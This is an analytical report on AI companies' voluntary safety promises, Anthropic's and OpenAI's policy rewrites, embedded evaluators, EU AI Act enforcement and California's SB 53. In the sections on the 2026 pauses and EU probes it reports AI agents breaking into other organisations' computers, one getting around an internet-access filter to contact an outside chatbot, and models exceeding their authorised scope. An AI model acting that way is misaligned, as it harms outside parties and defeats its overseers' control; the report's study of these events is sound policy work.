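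The type of company may matter more than the wording of the promise. Among the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, all five that belong to American groups have published a framework, and none of the four Chinese and French companies has. Nationality therefore predicts publication better than a signature does, though not perfectly, since Cohere, G42 and Naver are not American and have published frameworks. Even so, one could easily mistake a difference between companies for an effect of the pledge.

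All this evidence comes from a small number of companies that chose to sign, and no government has varied one feature of a promise while keeping the others the same. The evidence is fairly strong that signatures are a poor measure of compliance and weaker that deadlines help. There is almost no evidence on whether precise wording changes what companies do.

If the signatories of the White House Accord behave as companies did after Seoul, most will announce an auditor by the 31 December deadline, but outsiders will struggle to learn whether the audits are any good.

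## Whether promises survive when rivals stay out

Instead of breaking a promise, a company can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The first version, from 2023, had committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Under the new policy, whether Anthropic has promised to delay a model depends largely on its competitors.

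### What Anthropic promised before and after

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed the safeguards a model needed once it crossed a capability threshold. If Anthropic couldn't provide them, it would look for temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also monitor models in training. If one became as capable as the model it couldn't yet secure, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". That standard is a set of protections against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

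Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and so endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made this exception the general rule. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when the company will still delay a model.

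| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
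| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and can't show that its model is safe | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix, but it follows from the others. In April, Anthropic added a sentence saying it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, a much weaker promise than a commitment to pause. That sentence is still in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

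The condition in the second row is hard to meet because it applies to every close competitor. Suppose Anthropic has five, and each has a 90% chance of providing strong evidence of safety, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 59%. If each has a 70% chance, it falls to 17%. A single developer that keeps its evidence private would release Anthropic from the promise, even if that developer's model is safe.

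The commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. For less capable models, Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also promises to publish a list of safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic has therefore kept some unconditional promises but dropped the one that would have been most burdensome.

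### Did competition cause the change?

The new policy cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. But Anthropic also says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a case it expected, and no rival had yet forced it to act.

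Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. American politics had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for more capable models. The research institute RAND says security that could stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

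Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and the company saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Everyone involved therefore had a strong incentive to judge that a model hadn't crossed a threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgment, but he says he felt the pressure.

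A company without rivals would have faced the same ambiguous tests and the same unattainable security standard, but it could have paused and lost only revenue. A company with rivals would also lose its position, and the world might be little safer. Competition therefore explains why Anthropic found the old promise intolerable better than it explains why the promise was hard to keep. But a company that only wanted to protect its revenue would also have had reason to make the same change and give the same explanation, and nothing published so far distinguishes between the two motives.

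Karnofsky also says that the situation isn't a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement but both would prefer that everyone kept it. His evidence is that some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would react the same way to a rival that paused alone. To show that the dilemma doesn't apply, he would need evidence that some companies prefer a race even to a pause that everyone joins. If such companies exist, Anthropic can't win them over by offering to be careful on the condition that they are careful too.

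### Candour or retreat

A defender of the rewrite can say that Anthropic described its incentives honestly. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old text gave governments false comfort, and they can see from the new one that they can't leave safety to the companies. Anthropic also made this clear before the old promise required it to act. A company that waited until a dangerous model was finished would have had to explain the change while preparing to sell the model.

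Critics can answer that a company's promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic's old policy already let it lower its safeguards in response to rivals, but required it to admit the danger publicly if it did. METR's original proposal for such policies went further, saying that a developer that continued because others wouldn't stop should state explicitly that its work was no longer safe.

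Karnofsky argues against waiting for that moment. He expects that nobody would react to the admission, and that other companies would learn they can drop commitments that become inconvenient. But they could learn the same thing from the rewrite, which Anthropic made before any rival had created the danger described in the footnote.

A less careful company could also copy the looser policy. Karnofsky admits that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing". He hopes outsiders will compare companies' risk reports and shame companies with poor ones. Past grades give mixed support for this, since some companies that signed in Seoul had still not published a framework two years later.

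The new policy is convincing as a candid account of what Anthropic would have done, but it is still a much weaker promise than the old one. A government that had counted on the old policy has lost something, even if that policy was always worth less than it looked.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had written a similar exception ten months earlier. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to:

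- confirm rigorously that the risk had changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework includes a warning that the company's adoption of its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

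OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy. OpenAI's ordinary requirements stay in force until it announces an exception, which it can do only after a rival releases a dangerous system. Under Anthropic's policy, a rival may only need to be close.

The weak point is the judgement about overall risk, because a company may assume that a second dangerous model adds little once one is available. Anthropic's old footnote used the same reasoning. It works only if the models have much the same knowledge, so that a group that fails with one would fail with the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group seeking help with a weapon tries every unguarded model, and each gives it an independent 10% chance of success. Two models give the group a 19% chance and four give it 34%, so four models more than triple the danger from one, even though each company can call its own contribution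 small.

The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because the framework leaves open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A company that can decide how much assurance it needs may not have to use a competitor clause.

Laws limit what such clauses allow. OpenAI later published a separate document on how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, which says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. A rival's carelessness gives OpenAI a reason to relax those extra practices, but doesn't change its legal duties.

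### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, both companies paused some training after their agents broke into other organisations' computers, even though no rival had promised to do the same. Competition was therefore not the only influence on their decisions.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

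OpenAI went further in September, pausing other training of its most capable models after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. It also paused tests and other work in which the models used tools. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

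These decisions show that a company can restrain itself while others race, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence about a promise like the one Anthropic dropped. The August pauses lasted weeks, while Karnofsky was worried about years. The companies were also responding to faults in their own systems that had already done damage. An agent that ignores its limits is a poor product as well as a danger, so a company has commercial reasons to fix it even if it doesn't care about the public.

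The shelved release is the best evidence of the group because OpenAI gave up a product launch without setting a date to resume it. But it doesn't show how long the company would hold back a model that worked well and mainly endangered other people.

### An offer to go first

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI's dangers. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, criticised him for ruling out a slowdown on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei had changed his position, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

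His rivals were still competing with him after those eight months. He said the change came because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company's view of the danger can therefore matter as much as the number of its competitors.

Alberto offers another explanation in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled ahead of everyone else, which would make a joint slowdown less risky for them. He also notes that some people read the essay as marketing before Anthropic's planned IPO.

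Amodei wasn't the first to ask. In July, employees of frontier developers had published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for coordination backed by governments. He proposed a sequence that starts without them. It tries to solve the problem that makes Anthropic's own policy so easy to escape, namely that a company can't see whether its rivals are being careful:

1. Anthropic gives outside evaluators access like that of its employees, whether or not anyone else does.
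2. Other developers match it.
3. The evaluators check what each company does and report what they find.
4. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Each can accept a limit because it will learn if another company exceeds it.
5. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

The early steps carry little risk, and each is supposed to make the next one safer. Sharing an office with evaluators doesn't let a rival take the lead, but slowing down alone might. Amodei said that setting standards together would "go better with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also agreed with the employees that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

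Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would adopt embedded evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk endorsed the call for a slowdown but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public. Holding back a release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

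### What the companies had carried out by December

Anthropic took the first step on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they examine nor depend on it financially.

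The company has three levels of access, as Reuters explained in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Level | Evaluator named in October | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | A narrow question, such as one chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | None | More information | Without approval, apart from limited redactions |
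| 3 | METR | Similar to an employee's | Without approval, apart from limited redactions |

METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. This is a real concession, given Reuters' report a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

OpenAI had moved more slowly. It had published principles for outside assessments by the end of September, but in mid-October it had still only promised its version of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Until evaluators have the same access at both companies, neither company can use them to check on the other, and the plan can't move on to agreed limits.

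Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such access could help catch problems that arise before a model is finished, as the Hugging Face attack did. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. Apollo also warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings.

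Resources are an obvious concern. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Employee-level access gives a six-person team as much material to read as an employee has, and the team will miss problems in documents it has no time to read.

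According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors regulators place inside large banks but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank inspectors work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR, one of the evaluators, was chosen by Anthropic and can only publish its findings.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law alongside his company's voluntary steps. The principles include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei made the first voluntary offer and now wants the law to require the same of everyone, which suggests that he doesn't expect matching pledges to be enough.

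### Developers in China

No American arrangement covers the Chinese developers, though some have made promises elsewhere. Z.ai, 01.AI and Minimax signed in Seoul but missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. DeepSeek didn't sign in Seoul, but it joined the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024 through the country's AI Industry Alliance.

These domestic promises show that Chinese developers don't, as a group, reject safety commitments. But they do little to satisfy the condition in Anthropic's policy, which requires strong evidence that every close competitor can argue that its models are safe. Signing a promise doesn't provide that evidence, and no evaluator trusted by both sides works inside both DeepSeek and Anthropic.

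Amodei's plan also gives Chinese companies little reason to join. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also wants measures against unauthorised *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The request for restraint therefore comes from people who also want to keep Chinese companies behind. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

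In the plan, the restrictions are meant to keep outsiders further behind, so that the leaders can slow down for longer before somebody overtakes them.

### How much time the leaders can buy

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so the gap also roughly indicates how soon companies outside the American schemes can match the leaders.

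Suppose the leading developers, at full speed, would reach a dangerous level of ability in 24 months, and open-weight developers would reach it four months later. Amodei hopes a slowdown could provide "even an extra year or two", but that depends on what the open-weight developers do.

| Leaders' speed | Open-weight developers' speed | Who gets there first | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Leaders, after 24 months | None |
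| Half | Full | Open-weight developers, after 28 months | 4 months |
| Half | 80% | Open-weight developers, after 35 months | 11 months |
| Half | Half | Leaders, after 48 months | 24 months |

If only the leading companies slow down, then however much they slow, they can't delay the first model to reach the dangerous level by more than the time their rivals lag behind them. Worse, that first model would be one that its developer can't withdraw. This is the strongest support for the claim that companies that stay out can undo the others' restraint.

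The third row may be more realistic than the second, because followers learn from the leaders' published methods and products. If the leaders publish less and release later, the followers have less to copy. Restrictions on chips and distillation could also lengthen the lag. With a lag of 12 months, a slowdown by the leaders alone could gain a year.

The table covers only dangers that come from whoever reaches a given level first. Slowing down also reduces the risk that the leaders' own unreleased models escape their control, even if nobody else slows down. The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses dealt with this kind of risk. A two-week pause uses only a small part of a four-month lead.

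In four months, banks and power companies could use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a free copy of a similar model. Four months is too short to answer harder questions. Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and more than nine months later it still couldn't say whether its models made an attack much more likely.

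## What refusing Europe's code changes when a law still applies

Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, but the AI Act still applies to the models it offers in Europe. By contrast, a company that declines to sign the White House Accord takes on no duty.

### How the Act and the Code fit together

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, the company must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

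Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, which are at least as capable as the most advanced models and have a significant effect on the EU market. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. The Act therefore also covers the most capable Chinese open-weight models if their developers offer them in Europe.

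These duties are broad. The Act requires a developer to assess risks but doesn't specify how many tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Code fills in some of this detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, checks whether a company that signs follows the Code. A company that doesn't sign chooses its own measures, reports them to the AI Office and explains how they satisfy the Act. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) suggests a *gap analysis*, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code.

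The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. If the Code calls for an outside evaluation and a company uses only its own testers, the company must persuade the AI Office that its tests are good enough, though it doesn't have to hire an outside evaluator.

Following the Code doesn't prove that a company is obeying the law. Only formal European standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Code is a temporary tool until those standards exist.

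The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the three chapters ask for

The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The transparency chapter includes a form for recording the technical information the Act requires, and the copyright chapter describes practical steps for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

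That chapter contains ten commitments covering a model from development to use. The company first writes a safety framework like the ones companies promised in Seoul. It then identifies the risks of each advanced model, tests for them and decides whether they are acceptable before going further. If they aren't, it adds safeguards or holds the model back. It must also protect the weights from theft, name the people responsible for each risk and report serious incidents.

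Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could become a loophole while there are few evaluators.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

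As in Seoul, each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. The main difference is that a regulator sees the company's reasoning, though the public may see much less. Signatories send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model through a confidential system described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### What a company gains by signing

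| | Signatory that follows the Code | Company that doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follows the Code's measures | Reports its own measures and explains why they are adequate |
| Supervision | The AI Office mainly checks whether the company follows the Code | May get more requests for information and for access to its models |
| Fines | The Commission may count the company's work under the Code in its favour | No comparable promise |
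| First year, to August 2026 | The AI Office treated incomplete compliance with the Code as good faith | No comparable promise, though the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone |

These benefits are modest. The Commission says it "may" reduce a fine, and a reduction matters only to a company that expects to break the law. Extra requests for information are a nuisance, but the AI Office needs staff to send them and read the answers. Pisonero Hernández reported before enforcement began that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

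A company can sign only some chapters of the code, in which case it loses the benefits only for the chapters it leaves out. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that withdraws loses the lighter supervision but keeps its legal duties, whereas withdrawing from a purely voluntary scheme would end its commitment.

### Who signed and who refused

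The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, were not on the list.

In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the code. By September, eight had disappeared from the list and one had joined, leaving 21. The Commission's page doesn't explain the changes, but the eight were small organisations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute. None was a frontier developer, and the code's coverage of frontier development stayed the same.

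Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The Commission answers that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. This is legally correct, since Meta can comply in other ways. But Kaplan's complaint has some merit in practice, because a company that considers one of the Code's measures excessive may still have to explain to the AI Office why it left it out.

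xAI complained of "overreach", TechInformed reported. It must now show in its own way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its partial signature suggests that it had less objection to the safety chapter than to the other two. Had the drafters offered the Code as a single package, xAI might have refused all of it.

Chinese developers' absence from Europe's code matters less than their absence from the American schemes. The White House can't use the Accord to question a company that never signed it, but the Commission can question Chinese developers under the AI Act, though only as long as they want to sell in Europe. Arab48 reported that the Commission sent some of its first formal requests under the Act to Chinese companies.

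### Enforcement since August 2026

Christoph describes three powers that the AI Office gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market.

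Before giving such an order, the office can hold talks in which the company offers commitments. The Commission can make those commitments legally binding, so the company could face a fine for breaking them.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it would be €15 million, or 15% of turnover.

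The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". But it sent its first formal requests for information within a month, on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU.

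Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Most of them probably had to answer questions about copyright rather than dangerous abilities. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks. A separate set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

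According to Mondaq's analysis, requests to model developers are legally binding, and ignoring one can bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover. Christoph, writing in May, put the maximum at 1%. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". If such a request concerns a finished AI system rather than a model, the company doesn't have to answer, but it can be fined for a misleading reply.

The Commission didn't name the companies that received its safety requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests had skipped some developers because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies that refused the Code are getting the heavier scrutiny that the guidelines led them to expect.

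In September, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on companies' word.

The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's agent incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the Commission's questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

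In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the report is right, the proceedings will begin five or six months after the attack on Hugging Face. By the time of the report, OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model on its own initiative.

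Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act contains exemptions for research, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If a court disagrees with her, the Act will have a gap where some of the most serious incidents so far have happened. That gap will benefit both signatories and refusers.

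The procedure for imposing fines was also still in draft. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This gives officials time for complicated cases but puts little pressure to act quickly on a company that plans to release its next model within months.

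### Do signatories behave better?

The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and are implementing it. It has seen their confidential reports, so it can judge this better than most outsiders, but it also has an interest in the Code's success. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to check those claims, for example about test results and the computing used in training.

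The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gives a rough comparison of how careful companies are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all signed the full Code, scored highest, but Mistral, which also signed it in full, came last. Meta, which refused the Code, scored about twice as much as xAI, which had signed the safety chapter. Evidently, a company that signs isn't necessarily more careful than one that refuses.

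The companies' safety frameworks support the same conclusion. Meta's is more complete than xAI's, although Meta published it before refusing the Code. Mistral has not published a framework, but this doesn't prove a breach, because it may have sent one privately to the AI Office or may have no model that falls under the safety chapter.

This evidence doesn't measure compliance with the Code directly, and the institute collected it before the Commission could enforce the Act. The AI Office could allow a fairer comparison by publishing figures from its own records, such as how often signatories and other companies filed their model reports late or had to correct them. It could do this without revealing how any model works.

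Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the Code and Meta had refused it, yet all three had agent incidents, so signing didn't prevent them. Three companies are too few to show whether signing made incidents less likely.

### Twitter and the disinformation code

Twitter withdrew from another EU code, the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, in May 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought the company. The code asked online platforms to take steps such as cutting off advertising income from false stories and giving researchers data. It had no penalty for leaving, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, didn't apply to the largest platforms until late August. So for three months the Commission could do little more than warn Twitter.

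After that, the law applied to Twitter, by then called X, whether or not the company took part in the code. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings over suspected failures in content moderation, transparency and the design of the site, Christoph notes. It first fined X in December 2025, about two and a half years after the withdrawal, imposing €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission had punished some of the company's conduct, but it hadn't brought X back into the code or penalised it for spreading disinformation.

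A company that left the AI code today would still be subject to a law already in force. The Commission could start questioning it the next day, though the case of X suggests a fine might take years.

### How much one refusal costs

The earlier example of six developers can show how a law changes the effect of a refusal. Each developer has a 5% chance of causing a serious failure, and a strict code cuts that to 1%. Suppose the law forces a developer outside the code to cut its risk to 2%.

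| Situation | Chance of at least one serious failure |
|---|---|
| All six follow the strict code | 5.9% |
| Five follow it, and the law holds the sixth to 2% | 6.8% |
| Five follow it, and nobody enforces the law against the sixth | 9.7% |
| All six follow a weaker code that cuts each company's risk to 2% | 11.4% |

In this example, one company's refusal adds about one percentage point to the total risk if the law is enforced, and nearly four if it isn't. Weakening the code to win the last signature adds more than five points, so officials would do better to accept the refusal, even without enforcement.

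The real choice is harder because nobody knows these numbers, and a strict code might drive away more than one company. Still, EU officials had less reason to make concessions than people drafting a purely voluntary scheme. If the Code hadn't been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have adopted common rules for every provider. It could also have given the finished Code legal force throughout the EU. Instead, it negotiated the text with companies that were free to refuse it.

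The same bargaining could happen again when the Commission revises the Code. The AI Office will review it at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each new version. A company that finds the next version too strict can refuse to sign, and the AI Office will then need enough staff to judge whether the company's own measures are as good as the Code's.

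## Whether American laws get more from companies than promises did

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) leaves most of the detail to each company, whereas Europe's AI Act sets broad duties that a code fills in. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies had already promised to do much the same in Seoul, so the law gives a first indication of whether they behave differently when a state can sue them for not doing so.

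### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
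|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days |
| New models | Publish a basic report by the day of release | Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
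| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The same |
| Public statements | Don't mislead the public about catastrophic risk | Don't mislead the public about following the framework either |
| Whistleblowers | Don't silence or punish safety staff who report dangers | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

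The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and handles risks from its own use of its models. These requirements concern *catastrophic risk*, the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

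The law sets no thresholds of its own and does not require a company to halt a model or hire an evaluator. A framework that described a brief check by one outside expert might satisfy the clause on outside evaluators.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. These rules could matter more than the published reports, since outsiders can't observe much of the work a framework promises. Employees outside the safety team have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

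Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, while the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. The law also doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a breach that affects ten models as one violation or as ten.

### What changes when a promise becomes a duty

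SB 53 would have settled most of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's critics struggled in that dispute because the Seoul text set no deadline for a model card. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others, and must state in the report how far outside evaluators took part. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but a company could hardly claim that exemption for a model that anyone can use for free.

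SB 53 does much less to stop a company from weakening its framework. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. The law allows such a change if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. From then on, the company has to follow only the new version.

The duty may even encourage vagueness. A company that breaks a precise promise now risks a lawsuit as well as embarrassment, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will". The law also offers no reward for promising more than it requires.

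### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

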